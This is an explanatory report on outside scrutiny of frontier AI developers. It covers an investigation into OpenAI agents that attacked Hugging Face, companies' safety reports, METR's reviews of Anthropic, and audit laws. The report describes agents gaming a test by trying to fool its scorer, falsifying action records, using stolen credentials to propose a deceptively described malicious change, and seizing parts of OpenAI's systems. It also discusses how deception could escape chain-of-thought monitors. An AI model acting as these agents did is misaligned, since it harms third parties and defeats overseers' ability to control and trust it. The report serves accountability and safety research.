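For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for the message board's name. Some overlapped with the earlier ones, and the total came to about 1,300. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and linked 99 to agents in the new collection. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended early, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

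The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free API credits to analyse the data. METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August.

### What the investigators added

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers within hours of finding each other, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The agents believed this scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had reached by cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. These findings corrected press accounts, which, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue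 AI attack on Hugging Face*, had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

OpenAI's own accounts from the same day differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. Its blog post describes their efforts to get past the scorer, but the longer technical report says they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The difference affects what a developer should do next. Hiding the answers better might be enough if agents only want answers, but agents that already have them and keep working to deceive the examiner are a more serious problem.

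The two reports also seem to disagree about tampering. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the record of one or more actions. The examples it found were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may have been describing different logs, but readers can't tell. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement did not cover checking the report's claims.

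METR also found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical. The investigators searched for agents that had thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

OpenAI's report covers a much longer period, and its most damaging disclosures concern the company's own conduct. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked it to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

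The investigators could not examine the decision of 27 June. Their agreement covered 26 June to 13 July but excluded OpenAI's response. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps from that period. This may be correct if "steps" means the agents' route to Hugging Face, but the 27 June decision would surely count as a critical step in an inquiry into why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack.

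### What they could not examine

The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had encrypted it and removed even its own researchers' access. This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out some useful experiments. For example, the investigators could not give the model a task it could solve to see whether it still cheated, or test whether it would do something worse in other circumstances.

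They also could not examine the incidents during training in May and June, or the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's systems, which lasted until 19 July. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent another attack, and the question of whether the agents had hacked targets unconnected with Hugging Face.

As a result, METR could not confirm some of OpenAI's more reassuring statements. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software its customers use. CrowdStrike, the security company hired to help validate OpenAI's key findings, was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

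OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except the general scope and terms of METR's work. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. The public report paraphrases some of the others and labels them as paraphrases. It also states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

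### Using OpenAI's model to read the evidence

The investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. One person reading at an ordinary speed would need about six working weeks to read a transcript of five million tokens. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. OpenAI turned off the filters that had been blocking this work and raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

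The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it analyzed. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description, but the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

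METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treated the investigation as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and concluded that it fell short. That seems a fair warning about future incidents. But these investigators did not have time to read the evidence themselves, and they would have learned much less without AI.

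Some findings depend more than others on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. OpenAI had found the transcripts of almost 1,200 agents with a text search that anybody holding the data could repeat. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged which agents had taken part in the attack, so the figure of 700 participants is less certain. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker still, because a sympathetic or careless reader could easily miss evidence of deception. A second analysis with another developer's open-weight model would have been a useful check, and OpenAI could have run that model on its own machines without sending the transcripts anywhere.

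### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI called the work an independent investigation. It had set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and controlled the redactions, and it could decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident. Some people who discussed the report online criticised its narrow scope. One critic praised the investigators but said that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent, and thought that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without much of the scrutiny.

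According to METR's report, OpenAI twice brought the investigators back to address gaps they had identified, and it gave them data that showed how incomplete its earlier selection had been. METR called OpenAI "very forthcoming". As in its spring report, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies had affected the drafting and redactions. It added that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its claims and conclusions.

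The reply is convincing about the data for the week of the attack, because the investigators checked how much data they had, said it was not enough, and got more. It doesn't address the complaint about scope, since better transcripts from July could not show why OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June. METR and Redwood independently analyzed the agents, but nobody outside OpenAI's control investigated the company.

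### Measured against a full investigation

METR had published its own proposal for such investigations in July, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers in its spring risk report. The table compares the proposal with what OpenAI allowed.

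| What METR's proposal calls for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce its behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | Most of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July, and one transcript from before 6 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
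| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the agreement excluded training |
| Removing parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes | Nothing |
| Finding out whether the agents would have done something worse | Excluded |
| Judging whether the developer's remedies address the cause | Excluded |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, within two and a half weeks |

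The investigators learned more about what the agents had done than about why. OpenAI studied the causes itself by reviewing the agents' reasoning from past training. It reported that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for breaking into parts of its environment that it was not supposed to use. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. The explanation is plausible, but the investigators could not test it because they had no access to the training records.

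METR's proposal allows for a narrower initial investigation that gives the public basic facts quickly, and the August report did this well. This only partly defends OpenAI, because the company did not follow the report with a full investigation of the same incident. METR later agreed to study an OpenAI training run, which may answer some of the same questions, but it is a different run.

Some critics want AI companies to face something like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents. According to Particle.news' *NTSB Restores Public Docket as It Reviews AI Recreated Cockpit Audio*, the agency held two days of investigative hearings on UPS Flight 2976 in May 2026 and put transcripts and a spectrogram, a picture of recorded sound, in its public files. METR held its interviews in private and published 30 short extracts from the agents' reasoning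 in its report.

Air-accident investigators also withhold information. After internet users turned the spectrogram into an approximation of the cockpit audio, the NTSB took its files offline. It later restored access to all but 42 investigations, which it kept closed for further review to protect the crews' privacy and comply with federal law. An AI investigator with similar powers could still withhold a company's training methods. But the NTSB decided what to close, whereas OpenAI decided what METR had to leave out.

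METR also could not compel OpenAI to hand over evidence, but public officials have some power to do so. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. Officials could use a subpoena to obtain the records of OpenAI's decisions in May and June that METR never saw, but a state prosecutor who obtained 1,300 transcripts would probably need people like METR's investigators to interpret them. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams.

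## What companies' own safety reports tell outsiders

Outside investigators have looked closely at only a few models and incidents. For the rest, outsiders depend mainly on the companies' own safety reports. These reports contain a lot of useful evidence, some of it embarrassing to the company, but readers can usually check only a small part of it.

### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

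A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It writes a safety framework in advance, setting out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it will then put in place. By February 2025, METR was keeping a list of such frameworks from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

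Outsiders can use OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the GPT-5 system card to compare what the company promised with what it did. Under the framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's thinking model could do this, but it applied the High safeguards, mainly to prepare for stronger versions.

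But the company also writes the promises, and it can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the company's framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Listing the changes is good practice, but readers still have to work out whether a new threshold is stricter than the old one.

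A risk report covers a company's models together and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which it described as practice for possible future obligations under its own framework. Full reports followed in February and August 2026. The August report's chapter on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chapter also has a section on ways the assessment could be wrong and Claude's review of the assessment.

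A risk report looks back over several months, so it can include problems that nobody knew about when a model came out. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The company's assessment of that risk became less favourable as a result. A system card written during those eleven months would have described the safeguards as the company then believed them to be.

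A company still chooses which dangers its report covers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of its main risk categories. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an outside review of the company's report but had not.

### What GPT-5's system card contains

OpenAI's long and fairly detailed system card for GPT-5 covers flattery, false statements, deception, medical advice, attempts to get past the model's refusals, and help with biological weapons. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on the model. In one exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to plan violent attacks with GPT-5's thinking model and with the older o3, without knowing which was which. They rated the thinking model's answer as safer 65% of the time.

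The card also includes bad news that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. GPT-5's fast model did worse than GPT-4o at avoiding hateful threats and some sexual content, and it had become worse at putting OpenAI's instructions ahead of a user's. Two outside groups looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT through the web pages and emails it reads. They found ten notable problems, and OpenAI fixed only some of them before launch.

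OpenAI discloses in its GPT-5 safety report that it ran its tests for severe risks with the model set to write longer answers than API customers can request, so an outsider who repeats one of those tests may get a different score. It did not rerun its safety tests on GPT-5 Pro, the most powerful setting, because it considered the thinking model's results a good guide to Pro's. It also warns that its tests may understate what the model can do, because better prompts or further training might bring out more capability.

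Other AI models produce many of the scores in these reports. To count false statements in GPT-5's answers, OpenAI used a model with web access. People who checked a sample of the same statements agreed with that model 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the model was usually better than the people at spotting errors. That may be right, but readers who accept that GPT-5's thinking model made 65% fewer errors than o3 are relying on OpenAI's conclusion as well as on the count.

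The card leaves out some of the test materials, as well as the model's size, training compute and datasets. The biology tests, for example, include 350 virology questions that their creators have kept private, and OpenAI drew other tests from patterns in its customers' conversations. An outsider can learn what these tests were meant to measure and how GPT-5 scored, but cannot judge whether the questions were good.

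OpenAI has added to the GPT-5 system card since launch. The company first wrote that emotional dependence on ChatGPT was hard to measure and seemed uncommon. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* later introduced new tests for emotional dependence and compared the default model of 15 August 2025 with an update from 3 October. OpenAI had worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that it gave 65 to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies. In April 2026, more than eight months after launch, OpenAI added a section to the card on how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought. These additions are welcome, but people deciding whether to trust GPT-5 in its first weeks did not have them.

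### Checking one claim

OpenAI says in the card that GPT-5's thinking model deceives users less often than o3 did. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example when the model claims to have finished a task it had given up on. The table breaks the claim into parts.

| What OpenAI reports or assumes | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Asked about a chart that was missing, GPT-5 gave a deceptive answer 9% of the time and o3 did so 87% of the time | Any developer can run a similar test through the API for as long as the models remain available |
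| In a large set of conversations, a monitor reading the chain of thought flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's replies and 4.8% of o3's | An evaluator with the raw reasoning could try its own monitor, but would need OpenAI's conversations to check these figures |
| When the monitor flagged a reply, it was right 81% of the time, and it caught 84% of deceptive replies | An evaluator could relabel a sample of the internal conversations on which OpenAI tested the monitor |
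| The conversations were typical, and the "near-final" GPT-5 in the study behaved like the released one | An auditor with usage logs and both versions; everyone else has to trust OpenAI |
| Training had not taught GPT-5 to keep signs of deception out of its reasoning | An auditor with the training records; METR had to accept OpenAI's assurance |

The last row could change the result. If the monitor worked as well on real conversations as in OpenAI's check, about 1.7% of GPT-5's replies would have been deceptive and correctly flagged (81% of 2.1%). Since the monitor misses some cases, the true rate would be about 2.0%. The same calculation gives 4.6% for o3, so GPT-5's rate looks less than half as high.

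Suppose GPT-5 had learned to produce more innocent-looking reasoning than o3 when deceiving someone, so that the monitor caught only 40% of its deceptive replies. The monitor could still flag 2.1% of replies, but the true rate would be about 4.3%, almost as high as o3's. Outsiders could not tell from the published percentages whether this had happened.

There is no particular reason to think this happened. GPT-5 also did much better on the missing-chart test, where a monitor's blind spots for hidden reasoning should matter less, and OpenAI says it is committed to keeping its models' reasoning readable, so the claim is probably true. Even so, ordinary readers can check that GPT-5 improved on a staged test, but not how often it deceived people in practice, which is what most users would want to know.

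### Counting disclosures

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have compared companies' disclosures since 2023. Their newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on whether they disclose each of 100 particular pieces of information. The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM came first, xAI and the image company Midjourney came last, and OpenAI was among the large American developers in the middle. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects.

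Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored OpenAI on o3, although GPT-5 had been out for four months when the assessment appeared. OpenAI was one of seven companies that submitted their own reports for scoring. The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that ten developers averaged 37 in October 2023. The average rose to 58 for 14 developers in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers changed the indicators for that edition and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. Some of the fall must therefore come from the harder test and the different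 group of companies. A fair comparison would apply the same indicators to the same companies in both years.

A higher score also doesn't mean a company behaves better. One of the original indicators was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid to people who label data. A company could earn that point by publishing very low wages, while a company that pays well would miss it by not publishing them. This is reasonable for an index of transparency, but customers could easily mistake the score for a safety rating.

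The index also can't establish whether a disclosure is true or supports the conclusion the company draws from it. Someone has to check the report against the underlying evidence, as METR has done several times for Anthropic.

### METR's review of the February report

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its main argument was that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees.

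METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that this survey was weak evidence. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees would have given the same answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. A 40% chance is too high to support a conclusion of "very low" risk.

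The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five employees whose initial answers implied more risk to clarify what they had meant, but did not contact those who had given the reassuring answer. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but thought that people might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form.

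Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but an unclear answer doesn't show that the person believed the model fell short of the threshold. METR treated the discrepancy as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

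METR's broader objection to the argument was that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers. If models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast even though no model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this was likely but wanted to see an argument for it.

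METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months by then, with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field, and METR had run its own tests on it. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had reached a sound conclusion with an inadequate argument, and a similar argument about its next model might lead to a wrong conclusion.

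Anthropic had seen METR's criticisms before publication, and METR expected it to correct the miscounted answer and one other overstatement. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It wanted Anthropic to report measurements that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient.

### METR's review of the August report

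By August, Anthropic was assessing this risk by the pace of progress, which is closer to METR's concern. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is crossed when two conditions are met. First, Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the work rather than from something else, such as more computing power.

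Cotra argues that researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing power doesn't increase, the work required rises with the square of the rate of discovery, so finding methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra puts today's figure nearer ten because new ideas become harder to find, but calls this very uncertain.

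Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident about this than before. The private version of the report, which METR could read, was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

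In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give early warning, before the danger is serious. The public wording of the August report left out how close Anthropic's best estimate was to two, which is most of what a reader needs to know about a threshold. The wording was not exactly false, since the estimate was below two.

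Anthropic did not dispute much of this. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In early November, Anthropic told investors in papers for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

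### How much a review can check

A company can present any of these exercises as an outside review, although some are much more thorough than others. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the stated facts, but not whether those facts were right. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and expected future ones to have different terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both this review and the May one, but it let METR publish them without redactions.

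Outside assessments in a system card need the same caution. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. The assessment was a useful second opinion on Anthropic's data, and METR was open about how it was produced, but readers who see only METR's name might assume that METR measured everything itself.

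### What companies should share

In June 2025 METR published a proposal, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, on the information outsiders need to see these risks. It has since made more concrete requests, asking companies for test results on unreleased models, estimates of algorithmic progress, spending on research, and details of how they surveyed their staff. Much of this information concerns models that staff may be using long before release, when there is no system card.

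Companies have good reasons to withhold some safety information, besides not wanting to help competitors. If a developer publishes its test questions, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless. Real conversations contain customers' private information. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI declined to describe all its defences against hidden instructions in web pages because attackers would also read the description.

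For material like this, a company can publish a redacted report and show the rest to a reviewer, who can then tell readers whether the missing text affects the conclusion. Anthropic gave METR both versions of its first risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a later review, METR received five passages that the public could not see.

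Private disclosure can replace publication. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. It argues that this cannot create the trust and accountability that public reporting can. Customers, journalists and most researchers do not see what companies disclose privately.

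Companies also withhold information that would be harmless to publish, such as the questions in Anthropic's staff survey. A rival could have learned almost nothing from them about how to build a better model, but METR received them in private correspondence. If Anthropic had printed the questionnaire in its February report, any careful reader could have noticed that the most reassuring answer allowed for a 49% chance of being wrong.

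## Whether outside access should be required by law

Most of the outside access described so far came from agreements that a company could have refused. Laws in the European Union, California and New York have started to impose duties on companies, and a bill in the US Congress would go further. Of the three laws, only the EU's gives an outside body the right to examine a model. The other two mainly require companies to publish information and report accidents.

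### The case for voluntary access

A law that requires audits needs a standard for passing them, and there is no settled standard for frontier models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would task licensed auditors with judging whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Two auditors might agree that a certain disaster would cost $1 trillion and that the model is worth $500 million a year to society. If one puts the yearly chance of the disaster at one in 10,000, the expected cost is $100 million a year and the model passes. If the other puts it at one in 1,000, the expected cost is $1 billion a year and the model fails. No current method can establish which estimate is right.

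Rules based on today's practice can also become outdated. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing, and the law would not cover it. Every year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions. The federal bill uses the same threshold and lets officials raise it but not lower it.

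Companies may also tell more to people they trust. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, and OpenAI twice invited investigators back after the Hugging Face attack. Under the federal bill, an evaluator could refer a company to the Attorney General, so the company's lawyers might well advise staff to answer only the question asked. But METR has admitted softening its reports to stay on good terms with companies.

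Some in the industry opposed legal requirements when an earlier draft of the federal legislation appeared in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. President Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves.

### The case for compulsion

A company that gives outsiders access voluntarily can withdraw it. Anthropic did so when it dropped METR's check on its computing power midway through the autumn assessment.

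Companies that grant access voluntarily also choose what outsiders can investigate. OpenAI excluded its own response to the agents' behaviour from the Hugging Face investigation. A company has the most reason to exclude a subject when it expects the findings to be embarrassing.

Some companies volunteer little or nothing. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A careful company also bears costs that a careless rival avoids. A legal requirement would impose those costs on both, which should make it easier for the careful company to keep its evaluators.

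The immaturity of the methods is a better argument against prescribing particular tests than against requiring access. A law can require a company to open its records to a qualified evaluator and let the evaluator decide how to use them. The federal bill mostly takes this approach. Organisations seeking a licence would propose their own methods and explain how they would keep them current, and they would lose the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. The bill doesn't resolve the problem of the two auditors who disagree about a one-in-1,000 risk, but officials would at least see both auditors' reasoning, which they can't count on now.

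### What each set of rules requires

| Rules | Who is covered | What companies must publish | Must they admit an evaluator? | Enforcement and penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | A summary of the training content | Yes, if the European Commission decides to evaluate the model | The Commission; up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
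| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to deal with systemic risk | Usually, with exceptions | No penalties of its own; signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act | In use, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | No | The state Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
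| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A safety framework | No | The state Attorney General; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending on AI | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and redacted audit reports | Yes, for the upper two tiers | The US Attorney General and participating states; up to $1 million per violation per day, more for defying an emergency order | A bill, not law |
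| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The six companies that signed | Nothing about auditors' findings | Yes, an auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | None | Signed in September 2026; auditors due by 31 December |

The two state laws are mainly about disclosure. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk. A large developer must state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it can truthfully say that none were. It can also put the required information in a system card, so the law requires a document that OpenAI was already publishing when it launched GPT-5.

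SB 53 does let California enforce some of a company's own promises. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises the duties as disclosure, the assessment of catastrophic risk and incident reporting, but the text also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework promises an outside test before every major release, the Attorney General can sue a company that skips one, though companies can avoid this by promising less. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and these employees may reveal information that outside evaluators were not allowed to see.

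The EU relies more on its own officials. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a company complies when its documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can fine a company that refuses. GPT-5 came out five days after the duties for new models took effect, so OpenAI did not get the two extra years the Act allows for older models.

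The Code of Practice adds more routine outside testing. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable because there are few qualified evaluators, but a company that offers them poor terms may also struggle to find any. The code doesn't specify how much access evaluators must get, which is why researchers have proposed three levels of access. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. It must still comply with the Act, but it can show that it does in another way.

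### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The federal bill would create two checks. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A company that followed a weak framework could pass the audit but should fail the verifier's review.

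Both kinds of evaluator would have a right to the staff, systems and unredacted records they reasonably needed. The company could require them to work on its premises and could forbid them to take notes during the yearly audit. The verifier would also cover models the company used only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough.

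The bill would weaken a developer's control over redactions. Under SB 53, a developer decides what to remove from a published document, describes the reason and keeps the original for five years, but no official routinely checks the decision. The bill would still let a developer remove trade secrets and security details from the public version of a verifier's report. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the full report and could review a redaction if a state or federal official thought it too broad. If such a system had covered METR's assessment of Anthropic, someone other than Anthropic could have ruled on whether the missing evidence needed to stay secret.

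Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a disaster, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This would give small evaluators less reason to avoid the riskiest models, but also less reason to be careful. A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. However, it would still have some incentive to please the company, which would choose its own verifier.

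The process would be slow. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier got its licence that September, companies would have until September 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until early 2029. By then, developers that release several major models a year would have replaced most of their current ones.

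Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The government would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and the company could challenge it in court. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through this process. The bill would protect developers as well as the public. Anthropic, for example, got no detailed reasons for the June order on Fable 5.

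In return, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names the laws in California and New York and a similar one in Illinois as targets. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had identified the same threat to state laws in the June draft. The bill's supporters see this as an advantage, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* praises "a single, clear national standard". The exchange looks fair as the bill stands, because the bill's duties are stronger than California's, but it would be a bad one if Congress removed the verifiers and kept the ban on state rules.

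Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor HB9925, which the House sent to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

### What the Accord adds

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have under the accord: controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) likewise describes its terms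 as voluntary commitments.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, give it a narrow task and wait a year for the result.

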